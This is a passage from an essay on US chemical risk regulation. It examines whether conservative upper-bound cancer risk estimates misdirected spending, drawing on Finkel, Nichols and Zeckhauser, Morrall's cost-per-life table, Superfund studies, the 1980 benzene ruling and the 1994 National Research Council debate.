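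A more practical worry was that companies would have a reason to keep proposing theories, because any theory that predicts no risk lowers the average if officials give it some weight. But if experts think the new theory is as likely as the old one, the estimate falls only by half. To cut it tenfold, a company would have to convince them that the new theory is 90 percent likely to be right.

EPA's 1987 proposal for dioxin failed this test. The agency wanted to cut its potency estimate by a factor of 17, and described the new figure as near the midpoint of a range between a linear model and a threshold model. If EPA had given the two models equal weight and taken the expected value, it could not have cut the estimate by more than half. A 17-fold cut implies at least 94 percent confidence in the threshold model. Finkel had good reason to criticise the proposal, but it was not what Nichols and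 Zeckhauser recommended.

Latin worried about delay. In the late 1970s, federal agencies adopted general rules partly to avoid repeating the same arguments for each chemical. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration noted that industry had argued for a safe threshold in every proceeding on toxic substances. When EPA promised in 1986 to weigh all the evidence case by case, Latin expected higher costs and more chances for companies to obstruct regulation. Asking experts for probabilities on each chemical could have the same effect. An agency could reduce the problem by setting standard probabilities in advance, but would then have to defend them.

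### What a summary figure implies about errors

Finkel's more basic argument was that choosing any summary figure involves judging which errors are worse. Suppose society loses c<sub>u</sub> for each unit by which an estimate is too low and c<sub>o</sub> for each unit by which it is too high. An assessor wants the estimate with the lowest expected loss.

Let F be the probability that the true risk is below the current estimate. If the assessor raises the estimate by one small unit, there is a probability F that it was already too high, and the change adds c<sub>o</sub> to the cost. There is a probability 1 − F that it was too low, and the change saves c<sub>u</sub>. The assessor should keep raising the estimate until these balance:

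F × c<sub>o</sub> = (1 − F) × c<sub>u</sub>, or c<sub>u</sub>/c<sub>o</sub> = F/(1 − F).

At the 95th percentile, F is 0.95, so the ratio is 0.95/0.05 = 19. An assessor who chooses the 95th percentile treats underestimation as 19 times as bad as overestimation, per unit of error. Choosing the median treats the two as equally bad. The mode, the most likely value, is the right choice for someone who wants the best chance of being exactly right and doesn't care how large the errors are.

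Finkel wrote that the mean suits anyone who thinks larger errors do more harm. This is too broad, because the median is best if harm is proportional to the error and equal in both directions. The mean is best when harm rises with the square of the error. For lognormal risks, the mean is also somewhat cautious, because it is above the median. If a risk is uncertain by a factor of 10, the mean is at about the 72nd percentile. With proportional harm, that is the right choice if an underestimate is 2.5 times as bad as an equal overestimate. At a factor of 100, the mean is the right choice if an underestimate is 7 times as bad.

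So Finkel was right that switching to another estimate does not remove values. But officials can express the same values more consistently in the decision. Suppose they are willing to spend $5 million to prevent a cancer, and a control that costs $10 million has a 90 percent chance of preventing 1 cancer and a 10 percent chance of preventing 10. The expected number of cancers prevented is 1.9, worth $9.5 million. That is slightly less than the control costs, so they would reject it.

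If officials use the upper figure of 10 cancers, the benefit appears to be $50 million, and they are acting as if preventing each expected cancer were worth about $26 million. For a well-understood hazard that causes 1.9 cancers on average, they would pay only $5 million per cancer. They would therefore pay more to prevent a cancer when scientists know less about its cause, and few people would defend that policy. If they think $5 million is too low, they can raise it to $5.5 million for every hazard, and the control will pass.

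Latin defended protective assumptions on other grounds. He argued that a scientist can wait for better evidence, but a regulator who waits helps whoever benefits from the status quo. He also denied that a middle estimate is neutral. EPA generally left out of its calculations any type of tumour that had not increased significantly, even if the total number of tumours had, and the head of the committee that wrote its guidelines defended this as an attempt at a middle position. Latin asked why a middle position was desirable on a question of safety when scientists disagreed.

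This is a good reason to act before the evidence is complete, but a less convincing reason to use high estimates when choosing among hazards. Latin mostly compared acting on a substance with doing nothing about it, while Nichols and Zeckhauser compared acting on one substance with acting on another. When an agency chooses between substances, caution about one can mean neglecting the other. Both sides wanted agencies to make their policy choices openly.

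### Ranking errors with best estimates

Finkel also claimed that officials would often rank hazards incorrectly even if assessors replaced every upper bound with a central estimate. He asserted this in his article and referred readers to a separate report, where he suggested that assessors estimate the ratio between two risks and how uncertain that ratio is.

A simple calculation supports him. Suppose two risks are lognormal and independent, the best estimate of one is twice that of the other, and each is uncertain by a factor of 10. The risk with the lower estimate then has about a 1 in 3 chance of being the larger one. If each is uncertain by a factor of 100, the chance rises to about 42 percent.

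Choosing a different summary figure cannot remove errors that come from ignorance, but some figures add further errors. The next table shows this by comparing a well-understood hazard with two others that have lower medians and more uncertainty.

| | Well-understood hazard (uncertain by a factor of 2) | Uncertain hazard (factor of 10) | Very uncertain hazard (factor of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median number of cancers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
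| Expected number of cancers | 2.1 | 1.9 | 14 |
| 95th percentile | 3.5 | 6.6 | 44 |
| Chance that it is larger than the well-understood hazard | – | 28% | 38% |

An official who ranks hazards by upper bounds will put the uncertain hazard ahead of the well-understood one. This is the mistake that Nichols and Zeckhauser described, although here it leads to only 0.2 additional expected cancers. An official who uses medians will avoid this mistake, but will put the well-understood hazard ahead of the very uncertain one, which has nearly seven times the expected harm and which upper bounds correctly rank higher.

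Finkel gave a real example of an average far above the typical value. In a sample of 5,000 Pennsylvania homes, the average level of radon, a radioactive gas, was about 10 picocuries per litre, but only about 20 percent of homes exceeded that level. This example involves variation among houses rather than uncertainty about a single risk, but an official who looked only at a typical house would underestimate the total harm in the same way.

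Expected values rank the hazards in the table correctly if the assessor has described the uncertainty correctly. If the uncertain hazard's range were a factor of 12 instead of 10, its expected value would rise to almost 2.2 and it would move into first place. Experts can't distinguish between those two factors, but when the expected values are this close, choosing the wrong hazard does little harm.

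*Accommodating uncertainty in comparative risk* (Andrews, Hassenzahl and Johnson, 2004) describes New Jersey's attempt to rank its environmental risks. The project could calculate rankings that included the uncertainty, but they were too imprecise to be useful. Techniques for sorting the risks instead of ranking them still helped. Finkel (1995), in *Toward less misleading comparisons of uncertain risks*, criticized people who argued about whether a larger risk is always more serious, because they assumed that scientists could tell which risk was larger.

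### New products and missing tests

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought upper bounds made regulators too strict with new products. They cited the lawyer Peter Huber, who had argued that companies must prove new products safe, while regulators presume existing ones are safe until proved harmful. Risk estimates widen this difference because nobody knows how people will use a product that is not yet on sale, which gives assessors more room for high guesses. EPA had assumed that new dyes would stay in use for 40 years, although the average dye lasted less than a third as long. The agency was also unlikely to assess the older materials that a new one would replace.

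*Regulating Ambiguous Risks* (Viscusi and Zeckhauser 2015) later applied the argument to medicines, supposing that the FDA judged both the benefits and the dangers of a drug by the worst case. In a hypothetical example, a new drug is expected to save 10 patients in 100 and kill 4. If each figure could be off by 4 patients either way, the worst case is that the drug saves 6 and kills 8, so the FDA rejects it. An older drug is expected to save 5 and kill 3, and each figure could be off by half a patient. In the worst case it saves 4.5 and kills 3.5, so the FDA approves it, although its expected net benefit is only a third as large. Viscusi and Zeckhauser conceded that nobody had documented this kind of conservatism well at the FDA.

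They went further and argued that if two options have the same expected risk, regulators should often prefer the uncertain one, because they can learn from it. Suppose a patient needs treatment in each of two periods. One treatment is known to work half the time. The other's success rate could be anything from 0 to 100 percent, with every value equally likely, so it also has a 50 percent chance of working at first. If it works, its chance of working again rises to 67 percent and the patient stays with it. If it fails, the patient switches to the known treatment. The expected number of healthy periods is 0.5 + (0.5 × 0.67) + (0.5 × 0.5), or about 1.08, compared with 1 from using the known treatment twice.

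This reasoning is much weaker for carcinogens. Doctors can often see within months whether a drug works, but a cancer may appear decades after exposure, and usually nobody can tell what caused it. By the time regulators learned that a new chemical was dangerous, many people would already have been exposed. Regulators might reasonably demand more evidence before approving a new chemical, even if its expected risk were no higher than that of an older one.

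Finkel said that the rule of using the highest test result discourages companies from paying for more tests. This also makes unequal exaggeration harder to correct, because more data would reveal it. But high estimates give companies a strong reason to pay for research that might persuade an agency to abandon its usual method, as industry did with methylene chloride. Finkel suspected that companies tended to choose research likely to lower estimates. If so, chemicals with wealthy manufacturers will end up with less exaggerated estimates than those without, which is another source of unequal exaggeration.

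### When the argument holds

In the example of A and B, the regulator has one budget, so removing B means leaving A alone. *Hazards* makes the same assumption when it warns that money or attention spent on one risk is not available for another. This is clearly true of an agency's staff and time, but less clearly true of the cost of controls, most of which falls on the companies that make or use a substance. If the makers of B are spared an unnecessary rule, they will not spend the savings on removing A. Exaggerating B's risk then still wastes money, but it doesn't necessarily lead to more deaths.

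The costs of control also have to be similar, or officials have to take them into account. If removing A costs $30 million and removing B costs $10 million, B is the better choice even with perfect estimates, because removing it costs $1 million per cancer prevented, compared with $1.5 million for A.

For upper bounds to misdirect regulation, they must also influence what officials do. In 1989 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an environmental group, estimated that as many as 5,300 of the country's 22 million preschool children might eventually get cancer from Alar, a chemical used on apples. Finkel doubted that the public would have found an estimate of 530 any more acceptable. If officials respond more to public alarm than to risk estimates, better estimates may not change their priorities.

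Finally, the difference in exaggeration has to be large compared with the difference in true risk. *Hazards* suggests that officials may be able to rank carcinogens reasonably well when assessors use the same conservative assumptions for all of them. Mistakes are more likely when officials compare a chemical whose risk is estimated only from animal tests with a hazard such as lead or car accidents, for which there is evidence of harm to people at ordinary exposures.

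## Evidence on whether US spending was misdirected

Nichols and Zeckhauser thought this kind of mistake was already common. They claimed that the federal government spent more on controlling carcinogens, compared with other hazards, than the likely benefits justified. As evidence, they cited an article by an economist at the Office of Management and Budget in the same issue of the magazine *Regulation*.

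### The cost of each life saved

That article was John Morrall's *A Review of the Record* (1986). Morrall took 44 federal rules meant to prevent deaths and used the agencies' own estimates of costs and lives saved to calculate what each rule cost per life. His table lists the rules from least to most expensive per life saved, with car safety near the top. Steering columns that collapse in a crash saved 1,300 lives a year at $100,000 per life, and a rule requiring air bags or automatic seat belts saved 1,850 at $300,000 per life. Most of the rules at the bottom concern carcinogens. The last is a proposed limit on formaldehyde in workplaces, at $72 billion per life.

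Some cancer rules were inexpensive. EPA's 1979 limit on trihalomethanes, a group of chlorine by-products in drinking water, saved an estimated 322 lives a year at $300,000 each, the same cost per life saved as air bags.

Morrall's table is weak evidence that exaggerated risks led officials to adopt costly rules, because agencies had rejected eight of the 11 most expensive rules and were still considering the other three. One of the rejected rules would have controlled benzene from maleic anhydride plants, which had become a priority because of an inflated emission estimate.

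In *Regulatory Costs of Mythic Proportions* (1998), the legal scholar Lisa Heinzerling made the same objection and two others. She compared the table, which scholars had repeated for a decade without checking, to an urban legend.

Her second objection was that Morrall discounted future lives by 10 percent for each year before a rule would save them. For a limit on arsenic in workplaces, this cut the estimate from 11.7 lives a year to about 0.35 and so multiplied the cost per life by 33. That corresponds to a delay of about 37 years, which would have multiplied the cost by only 3 at a discount rate of 3 percent. Discounting hardly changes the estimates for car safety rules, which save lives immediately. A 1987 reply to Morrall in *Regulation* objected that the method inevitably favoured safety rules over health rules, because many diseases take years to develop.

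Morrall defended discounting by arguing that an agency that discounts costs but not lives would prefer saving 100 people in ten years to saving 99 now at the same cost. The legal scholar John Donohue also defended it against Heinzerling, in *Why We Should Discount the Views of Those Who Discount Discounting*. These are good reasons to discount at some rate, but much of the gap between cancer rules and safety rules depends on a rate as high as 10 percent.

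Heinzerling's third objection was that Morrall replaced some agency risk estimates with lower ones. When an agency gave a range but relied on the top of it, he used a middle figure or the one he thought most reliable. In 12 cases he took estimates from published studies. For ethylene oxide in workplaces, he replaced an estimate based on animal data with one based on data from exposed people. He also reduced some estimates for safety rules, often by assuming that a measure would prevent half the accidents instead of all.

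According to Heinzerling, all but two of the rules cost less than $5 million per life saved if the agencies' original risk estimates are restored and future lives are not discounted. Studies of the extra pay workers receive for dangerous jobs commonly value preventing a death at $3 million to $7 million. But a rule may look affordable on an agency's own estimates only because those estimates are too high, which was Nichols and Zeckhauser's complaint. Heinzerling removed both adjustments at once, so her result does not show how much of the difference came from the risk estimates.

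Resources for the Future's *When Is a Life Too Costly to Save?* used EPA's own estimates of costs and benefits, without lowering them, for the agency's rules on asbestos, cancer-causing pesticides and carcinogens in the air. According to Reason's *The Price of Life* (1994), the asbestos ban cost $49 million per life saved, and action on 19 pesticides cost $51.5 million per life saved. EPA was therefore willing to pay about ten times the usual value of a life even if its risk estimates were right. Exaggerated estimates may have made the true cost higher still, but they can't explain why officials accepted about $50 million per life.

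Costs also varied widely among cancer rules from a single agency. *Does Overregulation Cause Underregulation?*, a 1981 article in *Regulation*, reported that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration's arsenic standard cost $20.2 million per cancer death prevented, while its asbestos standard cost less than $200,000. Simply describing cancer as overregulated and accidents as underregulated leaves out this hundredfold difference.

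### Five hundred ways to save a life

Tengs and colleagues (1995), in *Five-Hundred Life-Saving Interventions and Their Cost-Effectiveness*, extended the comparison to medicine. They searched databases, textbooks and conference papers for economic analyses of measures that prevent early deaths. They kept the analyses that were relevant to the United States and that included a cost per year of life saved, or enough information to calculate it. For example, a measure that prevents a death at 45 in someone who would otherwise live to 80 saves 35 years of life.

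The median cost per year of life saved was about $19,000 for medical care, $48,000 for preventing injuries, and $2.8 million for controlling toxic substances, nearly 150 times the figure for medical care. But these medians cover whatever measures economists had chosen to study, including some that nobody had adopted, so they do not show how the country spent its money.

In 1996 Tengs and John Graham tried to correct for this by estimating actual spending on 185 of the measures, which came to about $21.4 billion a year. They calculated that the same money, spent as efficiently as possible, could prevent about 60,000 more deaths a year. Critics of regulation often cited the figure as the toll of wasteful environmental rules. Heinzerling later objected that most of the environmental measures in the sample had never taken effect, so there was no spending on them to redirect.

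Tengs and Graham also reached the figure of 60,000 by assuming that a planner could redirect all the spending, but officials can't spend what companies save when the government drops a rule. They did not separate the effect of exaggerated risk estimates from other reasons for inefficient spending.

### Replacing high values with averages at Superfund sites

Superfund allows a more direct test, because researchers can recalculate the risk at a site with average assumptions and see whether EPA's rules would still call for a clean-up. Under EPA's 1991 guidance, a lifetime cancer risk above 1 in 10,000 normally led to a clean-up. If the risk was between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, managers could still order one but had to explain why.

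Viscusi, Hamilton and Dockins (1997), in *Conservative versus Mean Risk Assessments*, recalculated the risks at 141 sites, replacing EPA's high values with means for the concentration of each chemical, the years people were exposed, and the amount of water or soil they swallowed. EPA's estimates were 27 times as high as the ones based on means. With means, more than 40 percent of the sites that required a clean-up would have moved into the range where managers could choose whether to clean up.

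*The Benefits and Costs of Regulatory Reforms for Superfund* (Viscusi and Hamilton, 1997) gave more detail for 67 sites. The table shows the largest risk at each site from swallowing contaminated soil or groundwater.

| | EPA's assumptions | Mean assumptions |
|---|---|---|
| Mean risk across sites | 38 in 1,000 | 1.9 in 1,000 |
| Median risk across sites | 1.9 in 1,000 | 0.11 in 1,000 |
| Sites above 1 in 10,000 | 94% | 54% |
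| Sites between 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million | 5% | 43% |
| Sites below 1 in a million | 1% | 3% |

These comparisons probably understate the exaggeration, because they leave EPA's upper-bound figures for cancer potency unchanged. They also show only which sites would no longer have qualified automatically for a clean-up. Managers could still have cleaned up most of them, and other environmental standards sometimes required it.

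Viscusi and Hamilton counted the sites on each side of the thresholds but did not rank them again, and their counts are consistent with no change in the order. Dividing every estimate by 17, the ratio between the two medians, would have kept the sites in the same order and left about half of them above 1 in 10,000, close to the actual figure of 54 percent.

Some of the exaggeration could not have affected the order of the sites. Assuming that adults drink 2 litres of groundwater a day for 30 years, instead of the mean 1.4 litres for nine years, multiplies the risk estimate by 4.8 at every site where people drink the water.

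For chemical concentrations, by contrast, EPA used the lower of the highest measured concentration and the 95 percent upper confidence limit on the mean. With few samples, that limit can be far above the mean, so a poorly sampled site can look worse than a well-sampled one with the same contamination. Nichols and Zeckhauser described this kind of unequal conservatism. If the other two assumptions account for a factor of about 5, concentrations account for most of the rest, a factor of roughly 4 to 6 on average.

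### Most of the cancers were at one site

Viscusi and Hamilton also estimated how many cancers each clean-up would prevent over 30 years. They combined EPA's chemical measurements with census data and information on who used the groundwater. Their sample was 150 sites where EPA chose a remedy in 1991 or 1992, and 145 of these had some expected cancers.

EPA's remedies for the 145 sites cost $2.2 billion and would prevent 731 cancers, an average of about $3 million each. But 652 of the cancers were at one site, a Westinghouse property in Sunnyvale, California, with high levels of industrial chemicals called PCBs. Only ten sites had one or more expected cancers. At the median site, preventing a cancer cost $384 million. Hamilton and Viscusi's 1999 article brought these results to a wider audience, and *Superfund Waste* in The Wilson Quarterly summarised it.

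Viscusi and Hamilton then calculated what would happen if EPA cleaned up fewer sites.

| Sites that EPA would clean up | Number | Cost | Cancers prevented |
|---|---|---|---|
| All sites with expected cancers | 145 | $2.2 billion | 731 |
| Only those with a risk of at least 1 in 10,000 to an individual | 126 | $2.0 billion | 713 |
| The same, ignoring people who might live on the site in future | 86 | $1.6 billion | 710 |
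| Only those costing less than $5 million per cancer | 13 | $76 million | 704 |

The 13 sites in the last row cost about $107,000 per cancer prevented. The other 132 cost more than $2.1 billion in total and would prevent 27 cancers, at nearly $80 million per cancer.

All the figures in the table use EPA's conservative exposure assumptions, so officials could have noticed the imbalance without better risk estimates, by multiplying each risk by the number of people who faced it. EPA did not do this when it decided which sites to clean up, so a risk of 1 in 1,000 counted the same whether it applied to one household or to a whole town.

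Using mean values makes the imbalance worse. For 99 sites with enough data, Viscusi and Hamilton used mean concentrations and intakes, assumed that cancers appear ten years after exposure, and discounted them by 3 percent a year. The number of cancers fell from 699 to 204. Discounting reduces the number by a factor of 1.3 to 2.1, depending on whether it covers only the ten-year delay or also the 30 years of exposure, so using means reduces it by a factor of 1.7 to 2.5.

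This is much smaller than the factor of 20 or more for risks to individuals. One reason is that the estimate of total cancers doesn't depend on how long each person stays, since someone else usually moves in when they leave.

At the median site, the same changes raised the cost per cancer from $384 million to $6.4 billion, a factor of 17, while the total number of cancers across sites fell by a factor of only 3.4. Most of that total came from the Westinghouse site, so EPA's assumptions seem to have exaggerated the risk at a typical site about five times as much as at Westinghouse. The comparison is rough because the two calculations may cover different sites. Still, it suggests that the assumptions were more conservative at some sites than others and made the worst site, Westinghouse, look less exceptional than it was, although it still ranked first by a wide margin.

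Viscusi and Hamilton found that, on mean assumptions, 95 percent of the money removed only 0.5 percent of the cancer risk. On EPA's assumptions, about 97 percent of it removed nearly 4 percent. Either way, almost all the money went to sites with very few expected cancers.

These results depend heavily on the estimate for the Westinghouse site. If that estimate were ten times too high, the total would fall from 731 to about 144, though the site would still account for nearly half of it.

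Cancer is also only one reason to clean up a site. In *The Superfund Debate* (2000), a review of Hamilton and Viscusi's book on the same data, Katherine Probst noted that old mines are among the most expensive sites, and that the main worry there is often nervous system damage from lead. By counting only cancers, Viscusi and Hamilton made such clean-ups look almost worthless. They did check for other illnesses, and found that of the 113,000 people near the sites who faced unsafe levels of chemicals that cause them, about 100,000 lived near sites where the clean-up cost less than $100 million per cancer prevented. The pattern was different for ecological damage, which helped to set the clean-up goals at 21 sites. Only 4 of those clean-ups cost less than $100 million per cancer prevented.

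Probst also argued that judging a programme by total cancer cases is a moral choice. Pollution often moves slowly through the ground and reaches only a few neighbours, so a programme judged by that total will tend to leave them exposed. Someone who thinks everyone has a right to protection from a 1 in 1,000 risk will not consider all of the $2.1 billion misallocated.

House prices can also be used to measure the benefits of clean-ups, since buyers may care about any kind of harm. Greenstone and Gallagher (2008) compared areas around Superfund sites with areas around 290 sites that narrowly missed qualifying. They found that clean-ups, which cost $43 million on average, had almost no effect on local property values. This result relied on median prices across whole census tracts, which can easily hide effects close to a site. Gamper-Rabindran (2011) re-examined it using data on individual houses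 and blocks. Both studies address whether clean-ups were worth their cost, but neither tests whether high risk estimates caused any misdirected spending.

### Laws, politics and public opinion

Congress was responsible for part of the expense. In 1986, after critics accused EPA of making lenient deals with polluters, Congress told the agency to prefer permanent remedies and to meet standards from other environmental laws. A permanent remedy might involve treating the soil, which costs more than covering it or restricting how people use the land. At 101 of the 145 sites, the clean-up cost more than $100 million per cancer prevented. EPA had considered a remedy below that cost at only 14 of them.

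In other work, Viscusi blamed restrictive laws for the very high cost of saving lives through regulation. He also criticised conservative risk assessment, but on the separate ground that this policy can make market failures worse.

But EPA chose to use high exposure estimates, which the law did not require. It also chose to assume that people might one day live on a site that was then empty or industrial. In a New Hampshire case that Stephen Breyer described in 1993, a company went to court over $9.3 million of extra work at a waste dump. Children could already safely eat small amounts of the dump's soil on 70 days a year. The extra work would have raised this to 245 days, but the site was a swamp where no children played.

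Ignoring future residents would have saved $420 million across the sample but allowed three more cancers. In 1995, EPA began to base remedies on the likely future use of the land. Probst warned that such predictions can be wrong. Builders had put houses on a former industrial site at Love Canal in New York, and the disaster there helped bring about Superfund.

Viscusi and Hamilton (1999), in *Are Risk Regulators Rational?*, studied 130 clean-up sites and found that EPA's target risk levels depended largely on political factors and on common biases in how people perceive risk. Politics mattered most for the least efficient clean-ups. EPA also treated risks to hypothetical residents the same as risks to actual ones.

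In their 1997 article, Viscusi and Hamilton reported that, among sites with similar local pollution, those in areas with more minority residents were less likely to get onto the list for federal clean-up money. Yet at large sites where clean-up cost less than $5 million per cancer prevented, minorities made up 32 to 39 percent of the local population on average, compared with 17 percent across all sites.

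Resources for the Future's *Cleanup Decisions Under Superfund*, a study of 110 sites, was more favorable to EPA. It reports that the agency balanced costs and benefits as far as the law allowed. If so, the law deserves more of the blame. But in both studies, officials were responding to something other than the size of the estimated risk.

*Unfinished Business*, a report that EPA published in 1987, reached a similar conclusion about the agency's work as a whole. About 75 EPA managers and experts ranked 31 environmental problems by the risk that remained under existing controls. They ranked the problems separately for cancer, other illnesses, ecological damage and harm to welfare, such as damage to property. Indoor radon ranked near the top for cancer, and other indoor air pollution also ranked high, but EPA devoted little effort to either. Hazardous waste received much more effort, although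 it ranked only low or medium. The staff concluded that EPA's priorities matched public opinion more closely than they matched the estimated risks.

The rankings relied on judgment as well as data, and a low remaining risk can mean that a programme has worked. But the staff who ranked cancer risks used EPA's existing estimates, with their conservative assumptions. If the agency's priorities did not follow those estimates, errors in the estimates are unlikely to be the main reason for the priorities.

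High estimates might still have influenced the agency through the public and Congress. Belzer suspected this had happened with dioxins, which Congress singled out when it amended the Clean Air Act. He thought legislators were reacting largely to a potency estimate for one dioxin, and many scientists considered that estimate far too high.

*Responsible precautions for uncertain environmental risks*, a more recent paper based on survey research, reports that people respond too strongly to new threats with uncertain probabilities and outcomes. This suggests that people can overreact even without an exaggerated official figure. The paper warns that such overreaction could draw resources away from larger, known risks.

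Regulation of pollutants other than carcinogens can also be expensive. Freeman's *Environmental Policy Since Earth Day I* reviews the main environmental laws of the 1970s and lists vehicle pollution control among the programmes that did worst when he compared costs with benefits. Among the best were the removal of lead from petrol and the Superfund clean-ups with the lowest cost per cancer avoided.

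### How much the upper bounds can explain

The Superfund figures give a rough upper limit on how many clean-ups resulted from high exposure estimates. If EPA had used mean exposure estimates and left alone every site where it had a choice, about 43 percent of the sites that called for a clean-up on its original figures (40 of every 94) would have gone without one. The real share would have been smaller, because managers would have cleaned up some of these sites anyway. Lower potency estimates might have ruled out more clean-ups, but none of these researchers tested that.

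The same assumptions explain much less of the difference in cost between sites. By EPA's own figures, preventing a cancer cost about 3,600 times as much at the median site as at the 13 cheapest. The true ratio was perhaps 5 times larger, because the assumptions exaggerated risk more at some sites than at others. The factor of 3,600 arose mainly because EPA ignored how many people were exposed, and because remedies cost millions of dollars even where hardly anyone lived nearby.

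For cancer regulation outside Superfund, the share of excess spending that came from exaggerated risk estimates depends on how exaggerated they were, which nobody knows. EPA's rules on asbestos and pesticides cost about $50 million per life saved on its own figures, ten times a typical value of $5 million. If its risk estimates were also ten times too high, the true cost was $500 million, or a hundred times the typical value. The estimates would then account for a factor of ten, and laws and officials that accepted a very high price for preventing a cancer would account for the other factor of ten. If the estimates were only twice too high, they would account for a factor of two.

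## Alternatives to a single upper bound and what US law made of them

Officials who see only an upper bound can't tell how much of it reflects evidence and how much reflects caution. An assessor could instead report an expected value, a range or a full probability distribution, or could use the upper bound only to screen out small risks.

To see how these differ, suppose a chemical has leaked into the water of a town of 50,000 people. If risk is proportional to dose, each resident has an excess lifetime cancer risk of 2 in 10,000, and about 10 will get cancer from it. If the chemical is harmless below some threshold, and the dose in the water is below it, nobody will. Scientists put the chance that risk is proportional to dose at 30 percent. Filtering the water would cost $20 million, and officials will spend up to $5 million for each cancer prevented.

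| What the assessor reports | What officials see | What they would probably do |
|---|---|---|
| Upper bound | 10 cancers | Filter the water, for an apparent benefit of $50 million |
| Range | 0 to 10 cancers | No clear answer |
| Expected value | 3 cancers | Not filter, since the benefit is only $15 million |
| Distribution | 30% chance of about 10 cancers, 70% chance of none | Not filter yet, but consider paying up to $9 million for research |

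A definitive study could be worth at most $9 million. It would have a 30 percent chance of showing that officials should filter the water, and filtering would then bring a net benefit of $30 million. This calculation assumes that waiting for the study does no harm. Officials can't do the calculation if they see only the upper bound or only the expected value.

### When scientists don't agree on the probabilities

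An expected value requires a probability for each theory. If some scientists gave the linear theory a 10 percent chance of being right and others gave it 60 percent, the expected number of cancers would range from 1 to 6, and the advice would depend on whom the officials asked. An assessor can instead calculate how probable the linear theory must be for filtering to be worth its cost. The threshold is 40 percent, because 0.4 × 10 cancers × $5 million equals the $20 million cost of filtering. Scientists who can't agree on a probability may still agree on whether it is above 40 percent.

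A range requires no probabilities, but it may be too wide to help. Belzer described how the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) used five dose-response models to estimate the cancer risk from cadmium. At exposures near OSHA's proposed limit, two models gave a risk of about 1 in 1,000, which officials often consider unacceptable, and two gave essentially zero. No model had better biological support than the others at low doses. Ranges are also a poor way to compare carcinogens if every range starts at zero, because officials can then compare only the upper bounds.

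A full distribution contains all the information in the other reports, but it is the hardest to produce because it requires a probability for each theory and a distribution for each uncertain quantity.

Screening is the least demanding use of an upper bound. If even the upper bound is too small to matter, officials can drop the chemical without deciding which theory is right. If the bound is higher, they know only that the chemical needs a closer look. Screening fails if the supposed upper bound is too low, as the straight line was for vinyl chloride, or if an agency treats the screening figure as its final estimate.

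### The benzene decision of 1980

Industry used a high estimate in roughly this way in a case about benzene, arguing that the risk was too small to regulate. OSHA had cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from 10 parts per million to 1. An industry witness testified that, even under the most conservative extrapolation, existing exposures would cause at most two deaths every six years among about 30,000 workers. OSHA refused to rely on this estimate, partly because a study of about 600 workers with higher exposures had found seven extra leukaemia deaths over 25 years. It said it had to choose the most protective limit because no level of benzene was safe.

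The U.S. Supreme Court rejected the new limit in 1980. Justice John Paul Stevens, who wrote the leading opinion, said OSHA first had to show that long-term exposure at 10 parts per million was "at least more likely than not" to present a significant risk. He left the agency to decide what was significant, but said that a 1 in a billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water clearly was not, and that a reasonable person might well act on a 1 in 1,000 chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour. Over a 45-year working life, the industry estimate comes to about 1 in 2,000 per worker, which is much closer to Stevens's second figure than to his first.

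Stevens also wrote that OSHA was "free to use conservative assumptions" if reputable scientific thought supported them, and could err toward protecting workers too much rather than too little. Only three justices endorsed this passage. Justice Lewis Powell joined most of the opinion but not that part. The four dissenters would have upheld OSHA's limit, so the lack of a majority doesn't mean that most of the Court opposed caution.

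These two parts of the opinion are hard to reconcile. For the town, the linear theory is respectable and gives a risk of 2 in 10,000, but scientists think there is a 70 percent chance that the risk is zero. An agency that can assume the linear theory may find a significant risk even though it is more likely than not that there is none.

*Risk Versus Precaution* (2002), by the toxicologist Gail Charnley and the former EPA general counsel Donald Elliott, described the decision as a turn away from precaution. In the 1950s Congress had told the FDA to ban any food additive that caused tumours in animals, however small the risk to people, and in 1976 a federal appeals court had let EPA restrict lead in petrol without exact evidence of the danger. After 1980, agencies usually needed a quantitative risk assessment to defend a rule. In 1992 another appeals court struck down 428 workplace limits that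 OSHA had based on expert consensus, a method that European regulators use routinely. An EPA official told Charnley and Elliott that the agency needed only about 10 percent of its scientific analysis to reach a decision and did the rest for the courts.

### The budget office's attack in 1990

Because agencies needed a number to defend a rule, how they calculated it mattered more. Since 1981, most agencies had also had to send the Office of Management and Budget cost-benefit analyses of their largest rules. Belzer (2012), in *Risk Assessment, Safety Assessment, and the Estimation of Regulatory Benefits*, argued that policy choices hidden in risk assessments distort these analyses. An upper-bound risk estimate, for example, can overstate a rule's expected benefits.

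The budget office attacked conservative methods in the 1990 edition of its annual *Regulatory Program*. According to Belzer's summary, the office charged that worst-case assumptions could overstate the expected risk by several orders of magnitude, that assessors were adding margins of safety that officials should have chosen openly, and that the resulting estimates directed money to trivial cancer risks while larger threats went unaddressed. He wrote that the report "provoked a storm of controversy" within the agencies.

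His own examples mostly concern assessors who relied on whichever study gave the highest risk. For cadmium, OSHA used an animal test that gave a risk ten times as high as a good study of people, which it could have used instead. EPA based its decision to ban Alar on one positive animal study, although three high-quality studies had found no significant effect. Belzer wanted agencies to give every acceptable study an explicit weight. He admitted that the weights would be subjective, but pointed out that when an agency ignores a study, it also gives that study a weight, without saying so.

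This is a fair reply to people who consider the usual method more objective. But high estimates of risk are only one possible source of bias in a cost-benefit comparison. In *The Pebble Remains in the Master's Hand* (Finkel and Gray, 2021), Finkel reported that he had written several papers arguing that costs are often more uncertain than risks, and their uncertainty much better hidden. If companies or agencies overstate the cost of a rule, removing the caution from the risk estimate alone could make the comparison less accurate.

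### The 1994 debate over "plausible conservatism"

The National Research Council examined the problem in *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment* (1994), which Congress had requested. Its committee agreed that EPA needed principles for choosing default assumptions, which assessors use when they lack data on a chemical, and for deciding when to abandon them. The members couldn't agree on the principles themselves, so the report included two opposing appendices.

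Finkel, a member of the committee, wrote *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults*. Roger McClellan, who headed a research institute funded by the chemical industry, and Warner North, a decision analyst, replied with *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment*. The National Academies published both papers.

Finkel's plan had four steps:

1. EPA finds out which models knowledgeable scientists consider plausible and adopts the one that tends to give the highest risk.
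2. Assessors describe the uncertainty in the numbers that go into that model, and officials choose how cautious to be.
3. Assessors check the results against evidence, such as the largest risk that a negative human study would allow, and tell the public that the estimates are deliberately high.
4. EPA replaces the default only when scientists generally agree that another model is now the most conservative plausible one.

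The first step did not require assuming the worst imaginable case. Finkel had earlier pointed to evidence that risk sometimes rises faster at low doses than a straight line predicts. He thought this was plausible for particular chemicals but not as a general rule, so he kept the straight line as the default.

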